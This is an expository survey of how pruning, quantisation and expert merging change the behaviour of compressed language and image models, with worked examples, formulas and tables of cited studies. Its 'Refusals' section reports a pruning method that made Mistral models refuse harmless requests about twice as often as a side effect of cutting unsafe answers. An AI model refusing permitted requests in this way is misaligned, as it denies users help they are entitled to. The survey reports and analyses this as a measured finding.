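A compact model can have nearly the same accuracy as its parent and still give different answers on many individual inputs. Fidelity measures how closely the compact model's outputs match the parent's, including the parent's mistakes, so correcting one of those mistakes raises accuracy but lowers fidelity.

Suppose a parent answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Its compact version gets 60 of those 800 wrong, but it gets 55 of the other 200 right:

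| | Compact model right | Compact model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parent right | 740 | 60 |
| Parent wrong | 55 | 145 |

The compact model answers 795 questions correctly, so accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, from 80% to 79.5%. But 115 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The compact model may also give a different wrong answer to any of the 145 questions that both models get wrong, so the total number of changed answers is between 115 and 260.

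Researchers use the word "flip" for two different things. A correctness flip is a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. An output flip is any change in the model's top choice. The two rates are

correctness flip rate = (right answers lost + right answers gained) / number of questions

output flip rate = number of changed top choices / number of decisions

In the example, the correctness flip rate is 11.5% and the output flip rate is between 11.5% and 26%. As with NVIDIA's compact model and its parent on SWE-Bench, the two accuracies alone are not enough to tell how often the models agree.

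Fidelity matters most to people who already rely on the parent network. If they have checked it for dangerous mistakes, those results apply to the compact model only as far as the two behave alike.

### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced flips as a measure for compressed language models, counting the answers that changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Most of their tests used quantisation, which keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Across six quantisation schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the multiple-choice figures by 20 to 40%.

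They found the same thing with pruning. When they removed final layers from Llama2-13b, or deleted weights with the Wanda pruning method, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed at first, but the share of answers that switched between correct and incorrect rose steadily from the start.

Gains and losses are similar even though a good model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and a random change to a wrong answer on a four-option question has only a one in three chance of being right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. A small disturbance can change an answer only if the margin is small, and models tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong. In Llama2-70b the average margin on MMLU was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. After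 4-bit quantisation, 5.0% of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

If such a model had 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, it would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 became right, it would gain 18, so accuracy would fall by 1.2 points although 48 answers had switched between right and wrong. The share that become right is usually higher than a third, because the remaining options aren't equally likely, so the fall would usually be smaller and the number of switched answers larger.

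Perplexity can also stay the same when a model's predictions change. For example, if a parent network gives two successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4, and its compact version gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the product is 0.16 in both cases, so the perplexity is equal.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) looked for this cancellation in 1,707 comparisons from public test records, each between a quantised model and its parent on one task. The median correctness flip rate was 12%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but some answers had changed correctness in 128 of these. The median flip rate for the 145 was 7.2%. The records include only models that somebody chose to test and publish, so they aren't a fair sample of all quantised models. Recent company releases had about a third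 as many correctness flips as older community-made models, but their changes in accuracy were smaller by the same factor, so accuracy understated the change in behaviour just as much.

Correctness flips also determine how many questions a test needs. To have an 80% chance of confirming that a compact model's accuracy is within m of its parent's, when the true difference is zero, Singh calculates that one needs about

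6.18 × correctness flip rate / m²

questions. For the compact model in the example and a margin of 2 points, that is 6.18 × 0.115 / 0.0004, or roughly 1,780 questions. The 1,000 questions in the example are too few, so the half-point fall is poor evidence that the models are equally accurate, let alone that they behave alike. Singh also examined 16 published statements that a compressed model matches its original, and none of them had set a numerical margin in advance.

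### Measuring changes in probability

Flips record only the top choice, but a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Let p(v) be the parent's probability for token v, and q(v) the compact model's. Two common measures of the distance between them are

total variation = ½ × Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

KL divergence = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v) / q(v)]

where Σ means the sum over all tokens. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others, so it lies between 0 and 1. KL divergence, which Xu and Yu used to score damage in their search, is the average extra cost of encoding the parent's tokens with a code designed for the compact model. It has no upper limit.

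A tiny divergence can change the most likely next token, while a much larger one can leave it unchanged. The table shows this for two texts, each with three possible next tokens.

| | "tea" | "coffee" | "water" | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text, parent | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.20 | | |
| First text, compact model | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Second text, parent | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | | |
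| Second text, compact model | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.226 |

In the first text the top choice changes from "tea" to "coffee". In the second it is still "tea", even though KL is more than 200 times as large. The margin again explains the difference. Felicio (2026) proves in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that the top choice can change only if total variation is at least half the parent's margin. The parent's margin is 0.02 in the first text, so a total variation of 0.01 could be enough. In the second text it is 0.84, so a total variation below 0.42 could not change the top choice.

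Over many tokens, the relation between divergence and flips is much more regular. Felicio measured it in 802 copies of 19 language models, compressed or otherwise perturbed by methods including quantisation, magnitude pruning, Wanda, SparseGPT, layer removal and random noise. Each copy and its parent read the same text and predicted the next token at every position, and Felicio counted an output flip wherever their top choices differed. The ratio of the output flip rate to the average total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means that the copy's top choice differs from its parent's at about 4% of positions.

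KL is harder to convert into an output flip rate because it grows with the square of a small change in the outputs, while total variation and the gap between the two leading tokens grow in proportion to that change. The flip rate therefore grows roughly with the square root of KL, but the flip rate divided by that square root ranged from 0.13 to 0.57, depending on the model and the text.

Most of this variation comes from averaging KL over tokens before taking the square root. Suppose one text has a KL of 0.01 at each of 100 tokens, and another has a KL of 1 at a single token and zero at the other 99. Both average 0.01, but the square roots average 0.1 in the first text and 0.01 in the second, so the first should have far more output flips. Worked solutions to school mathematics problems resemble the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of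 the divergence.

Reports usually give only an average KL divergence, which is good enough for comparing two copies of the same parent model on the same text. Among pairs of copies whose output flip rates differed by at least 10%, the copy with the lower KL had more flips in 0.2% of cases. When the models and texts differed, the one with the lower KL had more flips in 10.8% of cases, and the one with the lower total variation had more flips in 1.3%.

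The ratio near 1 is an observed pattern, and the proof allows many more flips than actual compression produces. In a later test, the ratio fell to 0.91 on computer code for one new model. The measurements also don't capture how changes build up, because both models were given the same text throughout. When a compact model generates its own text, one changed token changes the input for every later token.

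### Distance from the parent and quality

A compact model's outputs can differ substantially from its parent's without being less accurate. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence from the parent (0.10) on a set of school mathematics problems and nearly the same output flip rate. The version made by magnitude pruning was 33.3 points less accurate than the parent, while the version made with Wanda was 4.8 points more accurate.

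Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of changes from their direction:

new score = old score + V × (2f − 1) / N

Here N is the number of questions, V is the number of correctness flips and f is the share of those flips that are gains. In the opening example N is 1,000, V is 115 and f is 55/115, so the score falls by 0.5 percentage points. It would have fallen by 11.5 points if all 115 flips had been losses, and risen by 11.5 if all had been gains.

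They then tested whether KL predicts quality on tasks such as coding and mathematics, using 28 quantised copies of one language model and 41 of another. Across all the copies, those with higher KL tended to score lower (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86), but most of that relation came from badly damaged copies. Among copies that kept at least 99% of the parent's score, the correlations were −0.07 and −0.23, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. In a similar group chosen for low KL, copies with higher KL still tended to have more correctness flips, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.55.

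The near-perfect groups had only 18 and 22 copies, and correlations tend to shrink when all the scores are close together, so KL and quality may still be weakly linked. None of the copies was pruned, but the two Gemma models, which differed greatly in quality, suggest that the same problem affects pruning.

### How much disagreement is normal

Networks can disagree even without compression. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the same image classifier several times on the same CIFAR-10 photographs. Each network was about 91.7% accurate, but two of them typically predicted different classes for about 8% of the test images.

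Giving the networks the same starting weights alone reduced disagreement to 5.7%, while showing them the examples in the same order alone made almost no difference. Doing both eliminated disagreement on ordinary processors. On graphics processors, whose calculations can vary slightly from run to run, 3.7% of predictions still differed.

In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), fine-tuned language models that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), 8-bit image classifiers that kept their accuracy differed from their parent models on 2.4 to 4.1% of decisions. Two 8-bit versions of the same parent, made with different calibration data, disagreed with each other about as often, so the choice of calibration data can matter as much as compression itself.

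Many of the answers that change under compression would probably also change under retraining, because both mostly affect questions where the model only narrowly prefers one answer. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) examined eight training runs of a small language model. On MMLU, questions with smaller margins tended to have more variable answers (correlation −0.57).

A count of changed predictions needs a comparison, and the right one depends on the purpose. Suppose a compact classifier differs from its parent on 6% of images, and a retrained parent would differ on 8%. The compact model is then the closer substitute. Liebenwein and colleagues found this pattern for some pruned classifiers. A hospital that has checked the parent's decisions on its own patients would still have to deal with changes in 6% of those decisions. Finding out how many of the changes come from deleting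 weights requires a comparison with a copy of the parent that has had the same further training but no pruning.

### Which images change

A small loss of accuracy would matter little if the changes were spread evenly over all inputs. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) tested whether they were by comparing groups of networks, which reduces the effect of chance differences between training runs. They trained 30 networks at each level of sparsity on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task was to tell blonde from dark hair. They pruned the networks gradually during training, so no pruned network had a particular unpruned parent.

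For each image, Hooker and colleagues compared the label that the unpruned networks chose most often with the label that the pruned networks chose most often. If the two differ, the image is a "pruning identified exemplar", whether or not either label is correct. The size of the majority does not matter, so an image counts even if the unpruned networks choose "crab" over "lobster" by 16 to 14 and the pruned networks choose "lobster" over "crab" by 16 to 14.

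They also tested each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes separately. For each class, they subtracted the network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, and checked whether the result differed significantly between compressed and uncompressed networks. The table gives the ImageNet results for 50,000 test images. Only one of the two 8-bit methods also does all its calculations in whole numbers.

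| Compression | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit weights and calculations | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

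Some of these counts are probably noise. The significance threshold was 5%, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass by chance even if compression had no effect. The 58 classes for 16-bit weights and the 68 for 30% pruning are not far above that. Rounding weights to 16 bits hardly changes a network, but it produced more exemplars than 30% pruning did. Roughly 2,000 images may therefore be borderline, so that any two groups of 30 networks could differ on them. Comparing two groups of unpruned networks would measure how much difference arises without compression.

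The effects of heavier pruning are much too large to be noise. At 70% sparsity, accuracy was only 1.7 points lower, but 372 classes had changed significantly relative to the average. Some of these classes did better than average and others worse, and the losses were larger on average than the gains. On CIFAR-10, pruning significantly affected at most two of the ten classes. Hooker and colleagues suspect that even the pruned networks had enough weights for that easier task.

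They conclude that quantisation does less uneven harm than pruning, mainly by comparing 8-bit networks with networks pruned by 90%, which were much less accurate. Quantisation has no clear advantage at equal accuracy, since the 8-bit networks with 76.46% accuracy had more affected classes than the 30% pruned networks with the same accuracy. It does look better at similar size. Reducing weights from 32 bits to 8 cuts storage by 75% and affected 119 or 144 classes, while pruning 70% of the weights affected 372.

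Exemplars were difficult to classify even without pruning. An unpruned ImageNet network correctly classified only 39.8% of the exemplars for 90% sparsity, compared with 81.2% of the other images. The definition of an exemplar partly guarantees this gap, because the most common labels from the pruned and unpruned networks must differ, so at most one can be correct.

To find out what made the images difficult, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 ImageNet pictures without knowing which were exemplars.

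| Property of the image | Exemplars | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Needs a fine distinction between similar classes | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Official label wrong or impossible to verify | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Drawing, sculpture or other abstract form | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Blurred, overprinted or otherwise corrupted | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Many of the changed labels are not clear mistakes. If a picture shows a canoe and a paddle, a network that changes its answer from one to the other may be just as correct as before. But mistaking one kind of crab for a similar one is a real error, and exemplars differed most from other images in requiring such fine distinctions.

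The differences were larger on deliberately corrupted images. At 90% sparsity, the pruned networks lost 5.3% of the unpruned networks' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, but between 7.5% and 40% on corrupted ones. Noise caused the largest losses, as in the experiments of Liebenwein and colleagues.

### Which texts and facts change

*As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exemplar analysis on text with two older language networks, BERT and a BiLSTM, using eight pruning methods, four datasets and 30 training runs for each setting. One task was to classify whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the unpruned networks correctly labelled "There is a woman painting" as following from a sentence about a woman painting a mural, while the pruned networks labelled the two sentences as contradictory.

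On this task, the pruning method that preserved BERT best produced exemplars in 3% of the texts at 20% sparsity, 8% at 70% and 28% at 99%. Several other methods reached 66% at 99% sparsity. A network that gives the same answer to every text would produce about that figure, because the three answers are roughly equally common. At that point, the exemplars no longer identify which texts are sensitive to pruning, because the network has stopped working.

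The exemplars tended to be longer, with more difficult words and more complex language. In the two datasets that sort documents by topic, they occurred in both rare and common classes, roughly in proportion to class size except in the most common classes. Hooker and colleagues had reported that exemplars disproportionately showed rare attributes, and suggested that large networks use much of their capacity on unusual cases. The text results are consistent with this, since a text can be unusual within a common class, but checking only the rare classes would miss many of the affected examples.

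The parent's margin and the frequency of an answer don't fully explain which facts a language model loses under compression. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026), facts that survived random damage to a model were also more likely to survive compression. After accounting for both margin and answer frequency, the median correlations between surviving damage and surviving compression were between 0.51 and 0.63 for three compression methods. Randomly damaging a parent before compressing it might therefore help identify the facts it is most likely to lose.

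### Stereotyped answers

*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) examines how pruning affects social stereotyping. It tests three language models on 12,148 questions that lack the information needed to answer them. For example, a question might mention a grandfather and his grandson and ask which of them had trouble with a phone. The correct choice is always "unknown". One of the other two choices fits a stereotype, so a model that guesses at random picks the stereotyped answer a third of the time.

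Rath and Maliakkal pruned each model at random, by magnitude and with Wanda. The table shows the share of stereotyped answers for Wanda, and the change in perplexity at 50% sparsity.

| Model | Unpruned | 50% sparsity | 70% sparsity | Perplexity change at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.519 | 0.405 | +3.5% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.332 | +46.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.149 | 0.144 | 0.381 | +27.6% |

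At 50% sparsity, Mistral-7B's perplexity hardly changed, but the model gave stereotyped answers nearly twice as often, and well above the rate expected from guessing. These answers became more common in all five categories tested, including age, religion and race. Perplexity rose much more in Gemma and Phi, but they gave stereotyped answers about as often as before. Change in perplexity was therefore a poor guide to change in bias, although only Mistral became clearly more biased at this sparsity.

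Rath and Maliakkal report that, at 70%, models gave at least one stereotyped answer in five attempts to 47 to 59% of the questions on which they had never given one before. They interpret these as new biases. But a model that guessed independently among three answers each time would give at least one stereotyped answer to 87% of questions, since 1 − (2/3)⁵ is 0.87. Gemma's overall share of stereotyped answers, 0.332, is also almost exactly what guessing would give. Much of the change at 70% may therefore come from models losing the ability to recognise questions they can't answer, rather than acquiring stereotypes, though this still harms the people the questions are about.

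### Refusals

Pruning can also change how often a language model refuses a request. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, deliberately used it to make models refuse more harmful requests. They adapted Wanda to compare the inputs to each weight while the model writes unsafe and safe answers:

importance = (Wanda score on unsafe answers) / (Wanda score on safe answers)

The weight's own magnitude appears in both scores and nearly cancels, so the ratio mainly shows whether the weight's input is larger during unsafe answers. The method finds the parts of the network with the highest ratios and removes 10% of the weights in one of them. It then recalculates the scores and repeats until about 3% of all weights are gone. The best version tries several sequences of cuts and keeps those that preserve safe answers while making unsafe ones less likely.

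The table gives the results for Mistral-7B. Usefulness is a score out of ten for general conversation.

| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| 3% pruned evenly in one step | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| 3% pruned by the search | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

Both pruned models lost the same share of their weights, but only one was still useful, so the direction and size of the change in behaviour depend on which weights are removed as well as how many. The safer model also refused twice as many harmless requests, so part of its improvement came from refusing more often in general. In a larger model, Mistral-Small, the same search reduced unsafe answers from 15.8% to 3.8%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 16.3% to 24.3%.

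## Do compressed language models still answer and reason?

Compressed language models often do well on multiple-choice tests but much worse when they have to write the answer. Test software usually scores a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options, so the model writes nothing. When a model does write, each token becomes input for the tokens after it, so a single token changed by compression can redirect the rest of the answer.

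Even rare token changes add up over a long text. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), a compressed copy of the language model Qwen3-8B was given answers that its parent had generated, and its top choice differed from the parent's at 124 of 6,531 tokens (1.9%). If the copy generated its own answers and changes came independently at that rate, its first 100 tokens would match the parent's only about 15% of the time, and its first 400 about once in 2,000 attempts. Many changed tokens are harmless, but in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), one changed token typically led to a different continuation. That paper compared two copies of a small model that differed only in their 16-bit number format, and in 24 of 59 cases the two answers had different lengths, by up to 236 tokens.

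### Demoted and erased answers

When a pruned model gives a wrong answer, it may no longer be able to produce the right one, or it may only rank the right one slightly below another answer. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by asking the same questions in several ways before and after pruning.

In one experiment, the pruning method Wanda removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B, without further training. The test used 200 questions in each of nine languages, each with a passage to read. In the open format, the model wrote a few words, always taking the most probable next token. In the multiple-choice format, it scored the right answer against three wrong ones. Pruning lowered accuracy on open answers by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili.

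Wen and colleagues then took the questions that the parent model had answered correctly in both formats, and measured the share that the pruned model answered correctly only in multiple choice. This share was 12% in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. The English share is much larger than the 1.1-point fall in accuracy, presumably because gains on other questions offset most of the losses, as they do in counts of correctness flips.

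Most of these answers were near misses. The first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 among the pruned model's 151,936 tokens, compared with 17 for questions the parent model had already failed. Wen and colleagues call such an answer demoted. If pruning had erased it, the model should also fail to pick it from a list, rank it low and almost never produce it by chance.

Random sampling gave similar evidence. The pruned model's most probable answer was right 37.8% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the parent. But when ten answers were randomly sampled from each model, the pruned model got at least one right on 56.3% of questions and the parent on 57.0%. Adding one solved example to the prompt also narrowed the gap between the two models, from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic.

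However, drawing ten samples produced the right answer for only 30% of the questions that the pruned model had failed, and someone must already know the answer to pick it out. Some of the failures are also doubtful. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the parent wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The scoring counts the second answer as wrong because it lacks the expected words, but it is only less precise. Because the model had a passage to read, the experiment mostly measures how well it extracts an answer and gives little evidence about facts stored in the weights.

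Wen and colleagues found signs of real loss in Bengali and Telugu and in the smaller Qwen3 models. Sampling recovered only 12% of the failed answers in Bengali and Telugu, compared with 59% in Swahili. But Bengali also had the largest share of answers that the model could still pick from a list, so the two tests give conflicting evidence about what pruning erased there. In the smaller Qwen3 models, multiple-choice accuracy fell as much as open accuracy or more, whereas the 8B and 14B models lost at most 2% in multiple choice. Size alone doesn't explain this difference, because Phi-3-mini, a small model from another family, could still pick half of its answers from a list without being able to write them.

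### Reasoning that does not stop

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working, often thousands of tokens, and end it with a special marker before they answer. A model that never writes the marker reaches its token limit without giving an answer. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen and colleagues pruned several such models with SparseGPT and tested them on the harder problems in the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark, allowing 16,384 tokens per attempt. The table covers only problems that the unpruned parent solved.

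| Model | Sparsity | Right | Never finished | Finished but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50% | 89.2% | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60% | 74.3% | 16.4% | 9.3% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 50% | 79.3% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 60% | 63.6% | 29.8% | 6.6% |

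When sparsity increased from 50% to 60%, the share of unfinished attempts rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in every model, while the share of wrong final answers changed by about one point. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that moderate pruning damages a model's ability to end its answer more than its ability to reason.

Their other results only partly support this. At 60% sparsity, only 41% of the 7B model's unfinished attempts already contained the right answer, typically about 2,100 tokens in. On AIME-25, a set of 30 competition problems, raising the limit to 65,536 tokens cut the 7B model's unfinished attempts at 50% sparsity from 42.5% to 12.5%. Accuracy hardly changed, so the attempts that finished with the extra tokens must mostly have ended in wrong answers. On hard problems, then, a model that fails to stop often hasn't found the solution.

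Nguyen and colleagues tested whether pruning had damaged the stopping signal itself by replaying the parent's finished solutions through the pruned models and measuring the probability of the end marker where the parent had stopped. For the 7B model on MATH-500, it was 0.996 at 50% sparsity and 0.924 at 60%, so the pruned model would nearly always stop if it were following the parent's reasoning. It fails to stop because its own reasoning doesn't reach such a point. At 70% sparsity, the probability fell to 0.040 in the 7B model and 0.130 in the 14B model. The marker was still more probable at the parent's stopping point than at earlier positions, but it was no longer the top choice, so heavy pruning does damage the signal.

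The moderately pruned models instead repeat themselves. At places where the parent had written a word such as "wait" or "hmm", Nguyen and colleagues compared two continuations, one repeating the previous paragraph and one moving on to the parent's next new paragraph. In the unpruned 7B model, the opening of the repeated paragraph was typically about four million times less probable than the opening of the new one. At 70% sparsity, it was only about 150 times less probable. When the models write freely, repetition also makes further repetition more likely. After a paragraph that repeated earlier text, the pruned 7B models repeated themselves again 28 to 33% of the time, compared with 3% for the parent.

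*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found the same weak point in models with 3-bit weights. These models' probabilities differed most from the originals' at words that open a new line of reasoning or express hesitation, and hardly at all at words within a calculation.

How often a pruned model gets stuck repeating itself depends heavily on the pruning method. In *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026), two methods each brought DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 50% sparsity, but 2.2% of its MATH-500 answers degenerated into repetition with one method and 96.8% with the other. Milder pruning can also lengthen a model's reasoning. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long-Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), Jing, Kang and colleagues removed 20% of the same model's weights. The pruned model wrote more redundant reasoning on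 problems it still solved, and long, unfinished reasoning on problems it no longer solved. The extra text can make a pruned model slower than the original despite its smaller size.

### Calibration on reasoning

Calibration data for Wanda and SparseGPT usually come from the web. Web text looks little like a model's chain of working, so weights that matter only for reasoning can seem unimportant. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *OBC-Prune*, compared web text with the model's own solutions, with a selection of those solutions filtered by difficulty and length, and with a method of their own:

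1. Sample 16 solutions to each problem, and keep the problems that have both right and wrong ones.
2. Take one right and one wrong solution. Hide one sentence at a time from the text that follows it, and measure how much the model's later predictions change.
3. In the calibration data, give more weight to influential sentences from right solutions and less to influential sentences from wrong ones.

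The table shows results on MATH-500 at 50% sparsity. An attempt counts as unfinished if it runs to roughly the maximum length.

| Calibration data | Unfinished, 1.5B model, SparseGPT | Unfinished, 7B model, SparseGPT | Accuracy, 7B model, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned) | 0.8% | 0.0% | 88.6% |
| Web text | 52.2% | 17.6% | 30.0% |
| Own solutions | 32.8% | 12.8% | 43.0% |
| Own solutions, filtered | 19.6% | 3.8% | 65.6% |
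| Own solutions, weighted by outcome | 16.2% | 1.6% | 71.6% |

Much of the improvement comes from filtering the solutions, before any weighting by outcome. Unfiltered solutions can be worse than web text. When Wanda removed only 40% of the 7B model's weights, accuracy was 63.4% with unfiltered solutions and 70.2% with web text.

Better calibration allows more pruning before accuracy collapses, but doesn't prevent the collapse. At 70% sparsity with SparseGPT, the 7B model with outcome-weighted calibration still solved about 46% of the problems. At 80%, its accuracy was below 5% with every kind of calibration. The pruned models in the stopping experiments also used outcome-weighted calibration, and at 60% sparsity they still left 16 to 30% of the problems unfinished.

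### Deleting experts or merging them

Another way to save memory in mixture-of-experts models is to merge similar experts, which keeps something of each, instead of deleting some. Lasby and colleagues found that deleting experts works better than merging them when models have to write. Merging had looked better in early comparisons, which mostly used multiple-choice tests.

Their explanation is that merging takes away some of the router's control. Suppose the router gives experts A and B weights of 0.3 and 0.1 on one token, and 0.1 and 0.3 on another. If a merged expert computes the average of A and B and receives the sum of their weights, both tokens get 0.4 times the same average. The router can no longer favour A on one token and B on the other. For a given token, the squared error is

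(gᵢ + gⱼ)² × (r − α)² × ‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖²

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the router's weights for the two experts, fᵢ and fⱼ are their outputs, r is expert i's share of the combined weight on that token, and α is its fixed share in the merged expert. The error disappears only if the experts are identical or the router always mixes them in the same proportion. In models with many small experts, neither is usually true.

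Deleting B affects only the tokens that would have used it, and the router still controls every other expert separately. Deletion can harm those tokens more than merging would, so the argument doesn't prove that deletion is always better. The argument is also simplified, because averaging the weights of two non-linear experts does not produce the average of their outputs.

The table compares REAP, Lasby and colleagues' deletion method, with two merging methods on the language model Qwen3-30B. Each method halved the number of experts. Scores are out of 100.

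| Model | Multiple choice | Coding | Mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 72.1 | 55.8 | 88.7 | 81.1 |
| Merging (HC-SMoE) | 54.2 | 36.4 | 72.8 | 0.8 |
| Merging (M-SMoE) | 45.1 | 39.7 | 83.1 | 72.5 |
| Deletion (REAP) | 50.3 | 54.1 | 85.7 | 71.8 |

A multiple-choice test alone would have favoured HC-SMoE, which could barely write. The merged models' probabilities started close to the parent's but moved away from them faster than REAP's did as an answer got longer.

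Very large models pruned with REAP lost little coding ability. With half the experts removed, the average score on short coding tasks fell from 63.6 to 61.9 for Qwen3-Coder-480B and from 63.1 to 62.4 for Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters. On SWE-Bench, Qwen3-Coder's score fell from 54.0 to 52.2, while Kimi-K2's rose from 55.4 to 57.6. Other abilities declined more. Kimi-K2's multiple-choice average fell from 78.0 to 64.3, and its score on conversations that need several rounds of tool use fell from 35.5 to 16.4.

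Here coding held up better than multiple choice, the reverse of what Wen and colleagues found. The calibration data probably explains much of the difference, since Lasby and colleagues included code in it. When they calibrated on general web text instead, coding scores collapsed, falling to zero in several compressed models. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, saw a similar effect in three smaller models after replacing a quarter of the experts with their average outputs. The models kept 92 to 97% of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5 to 65% of their scores on school mathematics problems and at most 17% of their coding scores. But after calibration on mathematics, one of these models, OLMoE, kept 97% of its mathematics score with half its experts removed.

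### Expert pruning in production

In *Prune, Don't Merge*, the web-hosting company Hostinger compared REAP with REAM, a newer merging method, on its own products. REAM doesn't add up the router's weights, so the error formula above doesn't apply to it directly. The table shows the results for a version of Qwen3-30B on 2,000 requests per task.

| Task | Parent | 25% deleted | 50% deleted | 25% merged | 50% merged |
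|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect mentions of colours or fonts | 98.8 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 97.1 |
| Copy a brand name from a description | 64.8 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 64.5 | 70.7 |
| Choose a product category | 81.7 | 80.7 | 75.0 | 76.7 | 71.3 |
| Describe a web domain | 93.5 | 80.5 | 71.3 | 62.4 | 63.4 |
| Write an email template | 70.2 | 71.1 | 45.3 | 40.9 | 25.1 |

The compressed models improved on brand names mostly because every description in the test contained a brand, and they answered "no brand" less often than the parent. Across this model and a second one, Nemotron, deletion was significantly better than merging in 16 of 20 comparisons, and merging was significantly better in two. Hostinger made each compressed model only once, so a different calibration sample could change the figures.

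Most of the drop in email scores came from format errors. A template scores zero if it breaks a hard rule, such as having an invalid data format or a layout that doesn't fit a phone. With half the experts deleted, the share of templates that passed every rule fell from 88.7% to 59.2%, but the average score of those that passed fell only from 79.2 to 76.5. The number of answers that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens rose from 6 to 102 with deletion and to 215 with merging.

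Domain descriptions failed in a different way. The English instructions required each description to open with "This domain is", translated into the customer's language. The compressed models increasingly copied the opening in English, then continued in the customer's language. With half the experts deleted, 96.8% of English descriptions were still acceptable, but the share of acceptable descriptions in other languages fell from 92.6% to 66.0%. The calibration text was at least two thirds English, which may have contributed, although English descriptions have no opening to translate and so can't fail in this way.

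### Repairs

Loops are the easiest of these failures to repair, because software can detect them as the model generates text. Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, kept only 64 of the 256 experts in each layer of a 122-billion-parameter reasoning model. On 44 of 120 programming problems, the pruned model looped until it hit the token limit. The unpruned model never did. Both models had 2-bit weights, so pruning caused the loops. The pruned model solved 71 problems and the unpruned one solved 107.

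Jha then tried several repairs. Lowering the probability of recently used tokens raised the number of problems solved from 71 to 86. Stopping an answer when it started to loop and generating a new one, up to twice, helped further. On 130 new problems, these retries raised the number solved from 89 to 104 without changing the weights. Jha also restored two experts per layer and trained small corrections to the others to bring each layer's output closer to the original's. With the same retries, this model solved 116. The corrections removed more wrong answers than loops, so they restored some ability to solve problems as well as some ability to stop. Editing the weights directly to remove the loops worked on the problems used to design the edit, but not on new ones.

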